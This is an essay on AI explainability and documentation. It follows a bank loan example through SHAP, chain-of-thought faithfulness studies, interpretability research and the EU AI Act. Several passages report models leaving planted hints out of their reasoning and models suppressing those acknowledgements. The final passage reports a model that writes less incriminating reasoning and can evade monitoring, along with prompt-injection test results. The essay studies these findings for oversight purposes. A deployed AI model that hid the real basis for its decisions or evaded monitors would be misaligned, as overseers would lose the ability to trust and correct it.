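The averaged explanation could be false for the refused applicant. It might give income and debt equal weight when the network that refused her relied almost entirely on debt. The bank could avoid this by also averaging the scores of its 25 networks and basing its decisions on the average score. If the same form of SHAP and the same baseline are used throughout, the SHAP values for an average of several models equal the average of their SHAP values. The averaged explanation of her score would therefore be true of the system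 that refused her.

### Evidence that could settle the question

Researchers could learn more about rival mechanisms by setting a network's parameters by hand so that it follows a chosen algorithm, then asking several teams to explain the network without telling them the algorithm. The teams' explanations would have to meet a stricter standard than the circuits in the XOR experiment did. Méloux and colleagues suggest one, based on the theory of causal abstraction, under which an explanation must account for all of the network's internal states and justify leaving any part out.

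If only the chosen algorithm passed the tests, the thousands of explanations for XOR would look like a result of weak tests. If different algorithms also passed, researchers could no longer claim that these tests identify the mechanism a network uses. Networks built by hand are probably tidier than trained ones, so researchers would have to repeat the experiment on trained networks of increasing size. They should also count two explanations as rivals only if some possible test could distinguish them, which would make the totals smaller and more meaningful.

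A bank can measure the effect of its choice of network more easily. It could train 25 equally accurate networks on the same files and count the applicants whom some would approve and others refuse. If there were very few, applicants would have little reason to care that the networks' explanations differed. If there were many, the bank would have to decide whether to tell the ones it refused that an equally accurate network would have given them the loan.

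## Whether explanation works for large language models

A bank that replaced its scoring network with a large language model could show a refused applicant the reasoning the model wrote out before deciding, which the old network could not produce. The bank's engineers could also try to map the computation behind the decision, as researchers in mechanistic interpretability have done for some much simpler questions. The written reasoning, or chain of thought, is much easier to obtain and anyone can read it, so people often rely on it.

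In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 1,000 papers whose abstracts mention chain of thought, so their figures are approximate. In 21.7% of the papers, the method or the safety argument depended on the chain of thought being a true account of how the model reached its answer. Among papers on medical AI, this was true of 14 out of 35.

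### Planting a hint

Barez and colleagues set four conditions for a faithful chain of thought. The steps must matter to the answer, the answer must depend on the steps, the text must disclose every critical factor (though not every internal calculation), and the reasoning must be sound. Barez and colleagues say soundness is not strictly required, but they also include it among conditions that are jointly necessary. It would be better to drop it, because a model can reason badly, and an auditor would want an accurate report of the bad reasoning.

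Lanham and colleagues tested whether a model's answer depends on the steps in its chain of thought by cutting the chain short or putting mistakes into it, then checking whether the answer changed. The effect varied widely across tasks. When the answer stays the same, it probably did not depend on the altered part.

Researchers usually test for undisclosed factors by planting a hint. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to one of the wrong answers, such as a professor's supposed opinion. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and a complete account would mention it. The score is

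faithfulness rate = influenced answers whose text acknowledges the hint / all influenced answers

This test doesn't require looking inside the model. The bank could run the same test by adding a note to some files saying that the branch manager expects a refusal.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers tested whether models' written reasoning acknowledged six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the model's answer, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that acknowledged it, so readers could not take detail as a sign of completeness. Further training that rewarded correct answers raised the rates modestly before they levelled off. When the researchers instead rewarded models for following hints to wrong answers, the models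 learned to follow the hints but typically mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the test on 12 models with public parameters, using 498 questions and similar hints. The models switched to the suggested wrong answer in 10,276 cases and acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. Acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models did not consistently have higher rates.

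DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this study, almost twice its rate in Anthropic's. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed since, and that the judges applied different criteria. The choice of judge matters. Young scored the same texts in two ways. One method had the language model Claude Sonnet 4 decide whether each text depended on the hint. The other used a program to search for telltale words such as "professor", and a panel of three language models judged only the texts without them.

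| What the hint claimed | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to word search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model had given this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor favoured this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question listed this answer as correct | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expected this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Somebody had obtained the answer key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

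The problem is clearest with the professor's opinion. A text that mentions the professor but then argues for the same answer on other grounds passes the word search without disclosing that the opinion was decisive. It might still be enough to alert an auditor, but it would mislead a reader who took the other grounds for the real ones.

Young also searched the reasoning and the final answers separately. About 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of the answers a user would see. He concludes that models suppress the acknowledgement, although a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway. Either way, a bank that showed the applicant only the final answer would give her a much less faithful explanation than the one in its records.

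Hint tests can miss unfaithful explanations, because a model that mentions a planted hint may still omit influences that the testers did not plant. Zaman and Srivastava have warned that the tests can also overstate unfaithfulness, and a text that omits the hint may describe other steps correctly. Results also depend on the kind of hint. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

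*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) objects to another common test, in which researchers remove the words that an explanation cites and see whether the answer changes. Asking a language model for an explanation can change how well it performs, so the model under test may not behave as it would without the request.

Explanations do better in tests of simulatability like Hong and Roth's. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), every model's explanations helped other language models predict its answers to altered questions. The explanations removed 11.0% to 36.5% of the errors that the predictors made without them, and chains of thought led to the same conclusion. So both kinds of text contain information about how models decide. But most of the errors remained, and *Reasoning Theater* (2026) notes that it is still hard to predict when a text will be unfaithful.

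### Why an incomplete text can still be useful

Suppose the bank's language model marks down people who apply after midnight, and its text mentions this in a quarter of the cases where it changes the decision. A refused applicant who reads her own text has a 25% chance of finding out. An auditor who reads ten such texts has a much better chance of finding at least one mention. If the mentions are independent of each other, it is

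1 − (1 − 0.25)¹⁰ ≈ 94%

The same text can therefore be adequate for the auditor and inadequate for the applicant. Texts that usually leave out the decisive factor would not give her the explanation that the EU Court of Justice requires. The auditor's advantage also depends on how often the model mentions that factor. If it mentioned the hour of application only 2% of the time, the auditor would have an 18% chance of seeing it at least once in ten texts.

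The auditor needs what researchers call monitorability. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) defines it as whether an outside monitor can recover a specific property of the model's behaviour from the text. A faithful text does not guarantee monitorability. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) points out that a monitor can also fail because the task is too difficult for it to judge. A loan officer might read a faithful chain of thought about a complicated business loan and still miss an error in the reasoning.

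*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) measures whether a person could follow a model's chain of thought and whether it contains all the reasoning a person would need to produce the same output. Several leading models scored highly. These scores do not measure faithfulness, because a chain of thought can contain all the reasoning needed to reach an answer even if the model reached it in a different way.

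Monitoring a model's written reasoning is most promising when a task is too hard for the model to do without writing its steps down. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes this need from a mere tendency to write steps down, which a model could lose without becoming less capable. Even this need does not guarantee that monitoring will work, because according to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), a model may need the extra computation it performs while writing even though the words do not reflect that computation.

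In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI studied how well models can reason without writing and control what they write. Both abilities are imperfect indicators of monitorability, but the researchers expect models to become harder to monitor through their text as they become more intelligent. OpenAI had already said in September 2026 that it was less able to monitor GPT-6 Astra than the previous model, as Mint's *Caution* reported.

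### Mapping the computation behind one answer

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or memorised a link between the two cities.

A model's neurons are hard to interpret because each tends to respond to many unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a replacement for part of the model, with 30 million features that often correspond to recognisable concepts. For a given prompt, they calculated how strongly each active feature affects the others and the output, removed the weak connections, and grouped related features by hand. The result is an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps from prompt to answer.

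In the Dallas graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". Dallas also connects directly to Austin, so a shortcut operates alongside the two-step route.

The graph describes the replacement model, and the original might work differently, so the researchers checked the graph by altering the original. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they swapped the Texas features for California ones, it answered "Sacramento". The explanation could have failed these tests, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi require, and the results support the claim that the model uses Texas as an intermediate step.

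Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in those cases their findings capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The replacement model does not reproduce the original exactly, so each graph includes "error nodes" for the difference, which nobody can interpret. The method also takes as given what information the model's attention mechanism moves between words, and does not explain why.

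*Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, a paper by an outside user, gives some idea of the gap. On two graphs about capitals, the groups of features the user's program picked out had an average replacement score of 0.53. The score measures roughly what share of the influence running from the prompt to the answer passes through those features, so nearly half bypassed them, even for one of the simplest questions studied.

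#### Checking the model's words against the map

Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model to add 36 and 59, then asked how it had got 95. It answered that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. But the graph shows that one set of features estimated that the sum was near 92, while another worked out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5, and the model combined the results. The model's explanation would help a child learn to add, but it doesn't describe how the model got 95. Because the explanation came after the answer, it is weaker evidence against chains of thought than Barez and colleagues suggest.

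In another example, which does involve a chain of thought, the model had to multiply the cosine of a large number by 5, and the user suggested that the answer was 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, as if it had calculated it, but according to the graph, it had divided the suggested 4 by 5. When the researchers changed the suggestion, the written reasoning changed to reach the new number.

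The graph exposed a false explanation here, as someone who insists on faithfulness would want. But it did not show why the model used the suggestion, because that depends on attention. The researchers also had a clear guess about what they would find, and they say a real audit would be harder without one.

### What a model can put into words

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, offered a partial explanation of why a model's words and its computation come apart. They looked for the internal states that a model could report, mainly in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their method, the Jacobian lens, estimates how a small change at one layer affects what the model will write, now or later. For layer ℓ they compute

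J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

Here h(ℓ, t) is the model's internal activity at layer ℓ and position t in the text, and h(final, t′) is its activity at the last layer, at the same position or a later one. Averaging over positions in 1,000 texts picks out states that generally dispose the model to produce a certain word, whether or not it does so in a given case.

When the researchers asked the model to think of a sport, the lens showed "soccer" just before the model named it. They replaced the soccer component with the one for rugby, and the model said "rugby".

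The researchers then split the model's representations of many concepts into the reportable part, which the lens picks out, and the rest. The reportable part accounted for only 6–7% of the variation in a typical representation. But swapping in another concept's reportable part put that concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, while an equally large swap of the rest did so in only 5%. The reportable part never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in the model's overall activity.

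Variation measures how much the activity changes, and the swaps show that a small change can have a large effect, so the figure doesn't mean that words leave out 90% of a model's reasoning. A passage whose next word had to be an adjective better illustrates what words miss. The model supplied one when the researchers asked it to continue the passage, but "adjective" appeared in the lens only when they asked which part of speech came next. When continuing the passage, the model therefore used a property of the text without representing it in a reportable form.

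If the bank's model used the hour of application in the same way, its chain of thought might include everything reportable and still omit the reason for the refusal. Gurnee and colleagues warn that the lens is approximate, and it mostly finds concepts that correspond to a single word or part of a word. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, but this is much less than an independent test of the main claims.

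### Evidence against sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders, which re-express a model's activity as a long list of features, had seemed the most promising way to make a language model's internals readable. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that autoencoders had done poorly at the practical task of detecting harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request absent from the training data. A linear probe, which is a simple formula fitted directly to the model's raw activity, was almost perfect, and a detector built on a few autoencoder features generalised worse. The team therefore gave its research on autoencoders a lower priority.

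In 2025, Thomas Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random parameters, and automatic tests rated the features about as interpretable as those from trained models. A readable list of features therefore does not by itself show that researchers have found concepts the model learned. Some image heatmaps had failed a similar check.

These results count against treating readability as evidence, and against using autoencoders where a simpler tool works better. They do not refute the Dallas graph because, although its features come from a related method, the researchers altered the original model and confirmed that these features contributed to the answer. Like testing from outside, the linear probe is limited because somebody has to decide what to look for before fitting it.

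### Whether to keep looking inside

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the best-known case for mechanistic research in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He wanted researchers to reliably detect most of a model's problems by 2027, and compared the goal to a brain scan. He also wrote that opacity is a legal obstacle in fields such as mortgage lending, where the law requires decisions to be explainable.

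The mortgage example supports Amodei's argument less than it seems to. The American and EU rules on refusing credit require lenders to give reasons, not a trace of the computation. A lender could look for those reasons by changing an applicant's file and rerunning the model, without seeing inside it. His argument is stronger for faults that nobody has thought to test for.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argued in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that language models are complex systems, like brains or the weather, which people cannot understand by tracing how each small part affects the next. A model may fill a terabyte, and they doubted that anyone could compress its workings into an explanation short enough for a person to grasp. They also argued that a decade of interpretability methods had produced little despite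 their promise. They preferred to start from large-scale patterns in a model's activity and work downwards.

Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument about compression weighs against a complete explanation, but few users need one. The bank may only want to know whether the hour of application affects its decisions, and that answer is short however large the model is. The argument is stronger against guarantees of safety, because a fault could lie in any part that the explanation leaves out. The work by Gurnee and colleagues does not fit neatly on either side. It came from Anthropic, but its approach is closer to what Hendrycks and Hiscott recommended, because it begins with what the model is disposed to say instead of building up from the smallest parts.

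Some researchers have stopped trying to settle the question in principle. In December 2025, Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team had moved away from attempts to reverse-engineer whole networks. They proposed judging methods by whether they help with concrete safety problems, and measuring progress on tasks with a clear result. This makes it easier to abandon a method that does worse than one that takes less effort. It also favours problems whose answers researchers already know, whereas Amodei mainly wants to find problems nobody knows about.

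In June 2026, Horvitz and West warned in a *Science* editorial that the window for understanding AI is closing. OpenAI's forecast is a reason to take such a warning seriously for models' written reasoning. The forecast matters less for the study of internals, since a developer can inspect a model's parameters however little the model writes, though an outsider who sees only the text cannot.

### Results that would change minds

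A blind audit could test both Amodei's hope and the doubts of Hendrycks and Hiscott. An outside group would train several large models with hidden faults, some of which never appear in the written reasoning. One team of auditors would read the chains of thought, another would only query the models, and a third would also examine their internals. If the third team found faults that the others missed in the same time, Hendrycks and Hiscott would have good reason to think mechanistic research worthwhile even without a complete explanation. If the third team repeatedly found no more than the query-only team, Amodei's supporters would have to explain why they expected it to do better on faults that nobody had planted.

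Lindsey and colleagues' figure of a quarter would also be more informative if someone measured it on a random sample of prompts. The argument about compression would look weaker if the share rose as models grew, and stronger if it fell.

Researchers would have to test chains of thought with more than planted hints. The bank could take real applications, change only the hour at which they arrived, and count how many of the decisions that changed had the hour mentioned in their chains of thought. If nearly all of them did, and the same held for other factors that nobody had planted, Barez and colleagues would have much less reason to object to treating the text as an explanation. People who rely on monitoring would have to give it up for any task that a model could do equally well without writing anything down, or while writing whatever its user asked for.

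## What documentation rules and templates ask for

Developers have to document their systems now, before anyone has run such experiments. They usually follow a template or a law, and its drafters had to decide whether to require an explanation and how to describe one. Many drafters chose words such as "interpret" or "understanding", whose meaning is part of the dispute.

### The original model card

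Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* that developers publish a one- or two-page record with every trained model. They were worried about systems whose faults were found only after release, such as face recognition software that failed to detect the face of Joy Buolamwini, an MIT graduate student. Their template has nine sections, which a bank could fill in for its loan-scoring network.

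| Section | What the developer reports | What the bank might write |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Who built the model, when, and what type it is | Neural network, first version, built by the bank |
| Intended use | Purposes, users and uses to avoid | Personal loans, not mortgages |
| Factors | Groups and conditions that may affect performance | Age, sex, place of birth |
| Metrics | Measures of performance and decision thresholds | Default rate among approved applicants; pass mark of 40 |
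| Evaluation data | The test data and the reasons for choosing them | Loans from the past two years |
| Training data | The same details, or at least the mix of groups | Older loans, with few borrowers under 25 |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each group and for combinations of groups | Error rates by age and sex together |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, risks and steps to reduce them | A mistaken refusal may leave someone without credit |
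| Caveats and recommendations | Remaining gaps | Nobody knows whether refused applicants would have repaid |

None of the nine sections is about explanation. Mitchell and colleagues mention it only among optional additions, such as heatmaps or explanations suited to particular readers. They suggest that such explanations draw on philosophical and psychological work about what makes an explanation good in different contexts, but they leave that question to each developer.

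The template does prompt developers to give reasons for some of their own choices, including their metrics, thresholds and test data. Selbst and Barocas wanted developers to record this kind of decision. The bank would have to say why it set the pass mark at 40, but not why the network takes off extra points when an applicant has both a low income and high debt.

A model card is mainly a report of tests. One of the two examples from Mitchell and colleagues covers a program that rates how toxic online comments are. Its first version did badly on comments containing the words "lesbian", "gay" and "homosexual", and its fifth version did better. A forum owner could use these results to reject the first version without knowing why it did badly.

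Mitchell and colleagues want results for combinations of groups because separate results can hide a problem. Their example is a failed 1976 lawsuit against General Motors. The judges saw that the company employed many women and many Black people, but missed that the women were white secretaries and the Black people were men in the factories. Likewise, if the bank reported the loan network's average score for every combination of income and debt, a reader would see the extra penalty, which the two Shapley values do not show.

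Mitchell and colleagues hoped that people affected by a model would use its model card to understand it better or to seek a remedy. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) reports a concern that the cards suit practitioners and regulators better than the people affected. A refused applicant could learn from the bank's model card how often the network is wrong about people her age, but not what lowered her own score to 25.

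Developers may leave out what a template describes only vaguely. Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025) suggest in *Model Cards Revisited* that published cards often lack ethical detail, possibly because the original template introduced ethics as a vague concept near the end. If they are right, developers have even less reason to write about explanation, which has no section in that template.

System cards cover a whole product but have a similar gap. In *Blueprints of Trust* (2025), Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues at the software company Red Hat divide a system card's usual contents into an overview with intended uses, details of the model and data, test results, and limitations with known biases. They argue that records of where the data came from contribute to explainability by showing how particular data points influenced a prediction. Such records cannot show this on their own. The bank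 might know the origin of every loan file and still not know which ones affected the applicant's score.

### A fact sheet for the explanation method

A model card has no obvious place to say how good an explanation method is, even if the developer includes an explanation. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (Sokol and Flach, 2019) offers a separate template for describing the method. The template lists 36 properties under five dimensions. Sokol and Flach filled one in for LIME, which explains a prediction by fitting a simple formula to altered copies of the input.

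| Dimension | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Which models, data and outputs the method can explain | LIME works with any type of model, but explains only individual predictions |
| Operational | How people use the method and what they need to know | LIME's numbers do not describe causes or tell people directly what to do |
| Usability | How good the explanation is for the person who receives it | Soundness, their term for faithfulness |
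| Safety | Leaks of information, misuse and stability | LIME uses random samples, so it may explain the same prediction differently each time |
| Validation | Tests with people or with artificial data | Researchers can create data with a known pattern and check whether the method finds it |

For soundness, the LIME sheet recommends calculating the mean squared error between the model and LIME's formula. Over *n* files, this is

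error = (1/*n*) × Σ (network's score − formula's score)²

Developers should calculate this error both near the case they are explaining and over the whole dataset. In the earlier example, the formula matched the network on the applicant's file and on the two files that differed from hers in one feature, so the mean squared error over those three is 0. The formula was 10 points too high for the file with neither problem, so the mean squared error over all four is 10²/4 = 25. A reader who saw both numbers would know that the formula is accurate close to her file but not further away. A sheet about LIME in general cannot contain these numbers, so the bank would have to calculate and publish them for its own network.

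Sokol and Flach admit that many of the properties are hard to achieve together. People tend to like simple explanations, for instance, but a simpler explanation may be less faithful. Sokol and Flach also require that an explanation be sound and that explanations of the same case be comparable across different models and training runs. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads later proved that these two requirements conflict when equally accurate networks rely on different features.

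The sheets are voluntary. Sokol and Flach avoided the word "standard" because they thought enforcing one might slow research. They also point out that anyone familiar with a method can fill in its sheet, whereas outsiders rarely know enough to document a company's data or services.

### The technical file under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act makes documentation compulsory for high-risk systems, including those used for credit scoring. If a software company sells the loan network to the bank, the company is the provider under the Act and the bank is the deployer. Article 11 requires the company to write technical documentation for national authorities and the bodies that check compliance. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, kept the requirement that the documentation be "clear and comprehensive" and contain at least the elements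 in Annex IV.

The European Commission's text of *Annex IV* has nine headings, and its requirements on system design come closest to asking for an explanation. The company must describe "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms" and "the relevance of the different parameters", state what the system was trained to optimise, and give the rationale and assumptions behind its main design choices.

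"General logic" could mean the procedure that trained the network, which the company's engineers know because they chose it. It could also mean the rules that the trained network follows, which the engineers may not know. A company that described only the training procedure would satisfy the first, easier reading, but an official would learn nothing from that description about the penalty for having both low income and high debt.

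"Parameters" is just as unclear. To an engineer, the parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and nobody can usefully list the relevance of each one in a large network. If the drafters meant inputs such as income and debt, the company could supply feature attributions. But different attribution methods, such as the two forms of SHAP, give different answers, and Annex IV doesn't say how to choose between them.

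The requirement to give a rationale is easier to apply, because it concerns what people decided. The company can say why it trained the network to predict missed payments and why it left out place of birth. It cannot give a rationale in this sense for a rule that nobody chose, such as taking points off people who apply after midnight.

Annex IV is much more exact about testing. The company must provide the metrics it used, test logs, and test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. It must also justify its choice of metrics and describe how it will monitor the system after selling it. An official could easily notice a missing signed report, but would find it harder to judge whether a description of the general logic was detailed enough.

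Smaller companies will be able to provide the Annex IV elements on a simplified form that the Commission must create. That form will determine how much they must say about a system's logic. Under Article 11(3), the Commission may amend Annex IV to keep up with technical progress, so it could replace "general logic" with a more precise requirement if researchers agreed on one.

### What deployers must be able to interpret

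The European Commission's text of *Article 13* requires high-risk systems to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The company must also give the bank, as the deployer, instructions for use.

A loan officer might interpret a score of 25 by knowing what it stands for, such as a high risk that the applicant will not repay. Zednik's back-office employee needed only this kind of knowledge. The company could provide this knowledge in a table of past default rates for each score, which would satisfy people who think testing can replace explanation. But "interpret" could also mean knowing why this applicant scored 25, and then the officer would need an accurate explanation of how the network produced the score.

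The list of what the instructions must contain does not settle which reading is right. The company must always state how accurate the system is, but it must include two other items only "where applicable": a description of the system's ability to provide information for explaining its output, and information that helps the bank interpret that output. A company whose network has no explanation function could argue that it has nothing to describe. A regulator could reply that the general duty in the first paragraph has no such exception.

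*Transparency and Provision of Information*, a guide to engineering practices for complying with the Act, links explainability techniques to several of these provisions and treats the techniques as a direct source of information for explaining outputs. That is justified only if somebody has checked that the technique describes the system correctly. A company could attach a heatmap or a set of SHAP values to every score and appear to comply, even if the bank's staff drew false conclusions from these explanations.

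The applicant's right to an explanation comes from Article 86, and she has to exercise it against the bank. Article 13 gives her nothing directly, but if the company's instructions contain little about how the network reaches its scores, the bank may have little to tell her.

### General-purpose models

Article 53 covers general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots, and has applied since 2 August 2025. It requires developers to keep technical documentation for the authorities. They must also give companies that build products on their models enough information to have "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of those models.

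This is an understanding of what the model can do, which companies can gain largely from test results. A company could know that a model summarises loan files well and does arithmetic badly without knowing how it does either. The Act's documentation list for these models does include the reasons for key design choices. For models that pose a systemic risk, developers must also describe their evaluations and any adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make a model fail.

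The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, turns these duties into a Model Documentation Form. The form covers the model's properties, distribution, intended uses, training process, data, computing power and energy consumption. It indicates which entries are for the authorities and which for companies building on the model. It has no section on how the model arrives at its outputs or whether its chain of thought is faithful to that process. A bank using a language model to assess loans could therefore receive a completed form and still not know whether to trust the model's stated reasons.

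### Later dates and late standards

The amendments of July 2026 postponed Articles 11 and 13 along with the other duties for high-risk systems. According to an online edition of *Article 13*, the duties will apply from December 2027 to listed uses such as credit scoring, and from August 2028 to AI in products that have their own EU safety laws. The amendments did not roll back anything already in force, according to the independent guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

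The postponement happened partly because harmonised standards were late. These European technical standards turn a law's general requirements into detailed ones. If a company follows a standard that the EU has listed in its Official Journal, authorities presume that it complies with the requirements the standard covers. The amendments also require the Commission to request standards that would help companies comply with the AI Act and the product safety laws together.

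A standard could specify what a loan officer must be able to do to count as interpreting a score. Without one, the company must decide this itself and, under Annex IV, describe in detail the solution it adopted. Two companies could sell similar networks with very different explanations, and each could claim its own was sufficient.

### Definitions from NIST and ISO

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a voluntary definition of explainable AI that separates whether an explanation is true from whether it is useful. In *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Phillips, Hahn and colleagues say that a system should give evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes. The intended audience should be able to understand the explanation, and the explanation should correctly reflect how the system produced the output. The system should also operate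 only under the conditions it was designed for and only when it is sufficiently confident in its output.

Because the principles are separate, a developer can use them to identify where an explanation falls short. The bank's linear formula is easy to understand but inaccurate for an applicant who changes both her income and her debt. She could not understand the full list of the network's weights, even though it is accurate. NIST also distinguishes an accurate explanation from an accurate decision, since a system may correctly report how it reached a wrong answer. The principles set no minimum for how accurate or how easy to understand an explanation has to be.

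The international standards bodies ISO and IEC take an approach closer to the pragmatists'. Their technical specification ISO/IEC TS 6254 (2025) describes methods for achieving the explainability objectives of different stakeholders, including researchers, industry, policymakers and end users. An adequate explanation is therefore one that meets the objective of the people who need it. Their general AI vocabulary, ISO/IEC 22989 (2022), defines explainability as a system's ability to express the important factors behind its results in a way people can understand. But factors can be important in different ways, which is why the Shapley values and the counterfactuals gave different weights to the applicant's income and debt.

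### Which position each text assumes

None of these texts belongs entirely to one side of the dispute, but most of them lean towards one or two positions.

| Text | Position it leans towards | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Model card | Testing | Results for groups and combinations of groups |
| Explainability Fact Sheets | Truth to the model and use to an audience | Soundness, but also brevity and fit with the user's beliefs |
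| AI Act, Annex IV | Testing, with reasons for the developer's choices | Signed test reports; "rationale and assumptions" |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Use to an audience, and truth | Deployers must be able to "interpret" outputs; information must be "correct" |
| AI Act, Article 53, and the Code's form | Testing | "Capabilities and limitations" |
| NIST's four principles | Truth to the model and use to an audience | A separate principle for each |
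| ISO/IEC TS 6254 | Use to an audience | Stakeholders' objectives |

The view that people are owed reasons has the least influence on these rules and templates. Annex IV comes closest to reflecting it, but the company gives its reasons to officials, and the applicant has no right under Article 11 to see them.

Two positions can conflict within one sentence of Article 13, which requires instructions for use to contain "concise, complete, correct and clear" information that deployers can comprehend. This is easy for most of the contents, such as accuracy figures and contact details, but difficult for an explanation of how the network scores people. The linear formula is concise and easy to comprehend, but it is incorrect for some files. The company could correct it by adding that it holds only for single changes, but the explanation would then be incomplete. The full list of weights would be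 correct and complete, but no loan officer could use it.

A lawyer could reconcile the requirements by reading "complete" as "containing everything the bank needs". The bank's purpose would then determine how much the company has to say, and everything it said would have to be correct. This reading works if the network follows a rule people can express, such as an extra penalty for having both low income and high debt. If the score instead depends on a pattern that matches no human concept, the company would have to choose between a description loan officers can follow and a correct one. Article 13 does not specify which requirement takes priority. But its first paragraph covers the system's design as well as its instructions, so a regulator could argue that the company should have sold the bank a simpler model.

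## What published AI documentation says, and how it could say more

Few developers have yet had to answer to a regulator about how they explain their models, so they mostly decide for themselves what to publish.

### How rarely model cards cover explanation

Puhlfürß and colleagues checked 26 sets of AI ethics guidelines, three documentation templates and ten published model cards against a list of 43 requirements. By their count, 21 of the 26 sets of guidelines call for developers to state how a model generates explanations and for whom. None of the ten model cards contains any information on explainability.

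Ten cards is a very small sample. If 26% of all model cards covered explanation, the chance that ten random cards would all omit it would still be 0.74¹⁰, or about 5%, so the result is compatible with about a quarter of all cards covering it. The sample also wasn't representative, since five cards came from a group that earlier studies had praised and five from the most popular models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. These cards are probably better than average, so explanation may be even rarer elsewhere.

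Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, examined 100 cards from the same site.

| Topic | Share of cards that mention it |
|---|---|
| Model design, test metrics and computing needs | Over 90% |
| Safety tests | About 65% |
| Bias and fairness | About 60% |
| Uses to avoid | About 60% |
| Interpretability | About 20% |

The two studies do not conflict. If 20% of cards cover interpretability, ten random cards would all omit it about 11% of the time. But the 20% figure does not show whether the interpretability information in those cards is correct, or even whether it is about the same thing, since researchers use "interpretability" in several senses.

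*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) found that only 32,111 (42.8%) of the 74,970 models it counted on Hugging Face in October 2022 had a card. The models with cards accounted for 90.5% of downloads. According to Sidhpurwala and colleagues, the site had over 1.7 million models by mid-2025, and more than half of its repositories had incomplete documentation.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores large AI companies out of 100 on how much they disclose. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40.69 in 2025. It may have fallen in 2025 partly because the Index added new questions and companies that year.

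Mamirov and colleagues also built a system for scoring disclosure. It gives 25 points out of 100 for safety tests and 20 for information on critical risks such as cyberattacks. It gives none for explaining how a model reaches its outputs, so a developer could get full marks even if no one can explain the model.

### System cards as evidence of understanding

Large developers publish much longer documents about their leading models. The summary at the start of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) consists mostly of test results. In one test, an automated attacker hid malicious instructions in material the model had to read. Astra resisted 99.79% of these attacks, up from 96.23%, so the share of attacks that succeeded fell from about one in 27 to about one in 480.

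A bank choosing a model could use this result to predict how well Astra would resist similar attacks, and Speith and colleagues count prediction among the abilities that make up understanding. But the result doesn't explain why the remaining attacks succeed. OpenAI had also trained Astra against an automated attacker, so the company's own tests may be a poor guide to how well it resists new kinds of attack. The card includes tests with an outside company, Gray Swan, which partly addresses this.

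In a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI also found that Astra had more control over its chain of thought and was less likely to write anything incriminating in it. Fewer flags could therefore mean that Astra misbehaved less, or that its misbehaviour was harder to detect. The findings on evasion come mostly from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, so they measure Astra's ability to do so rather than its usual behaviour.

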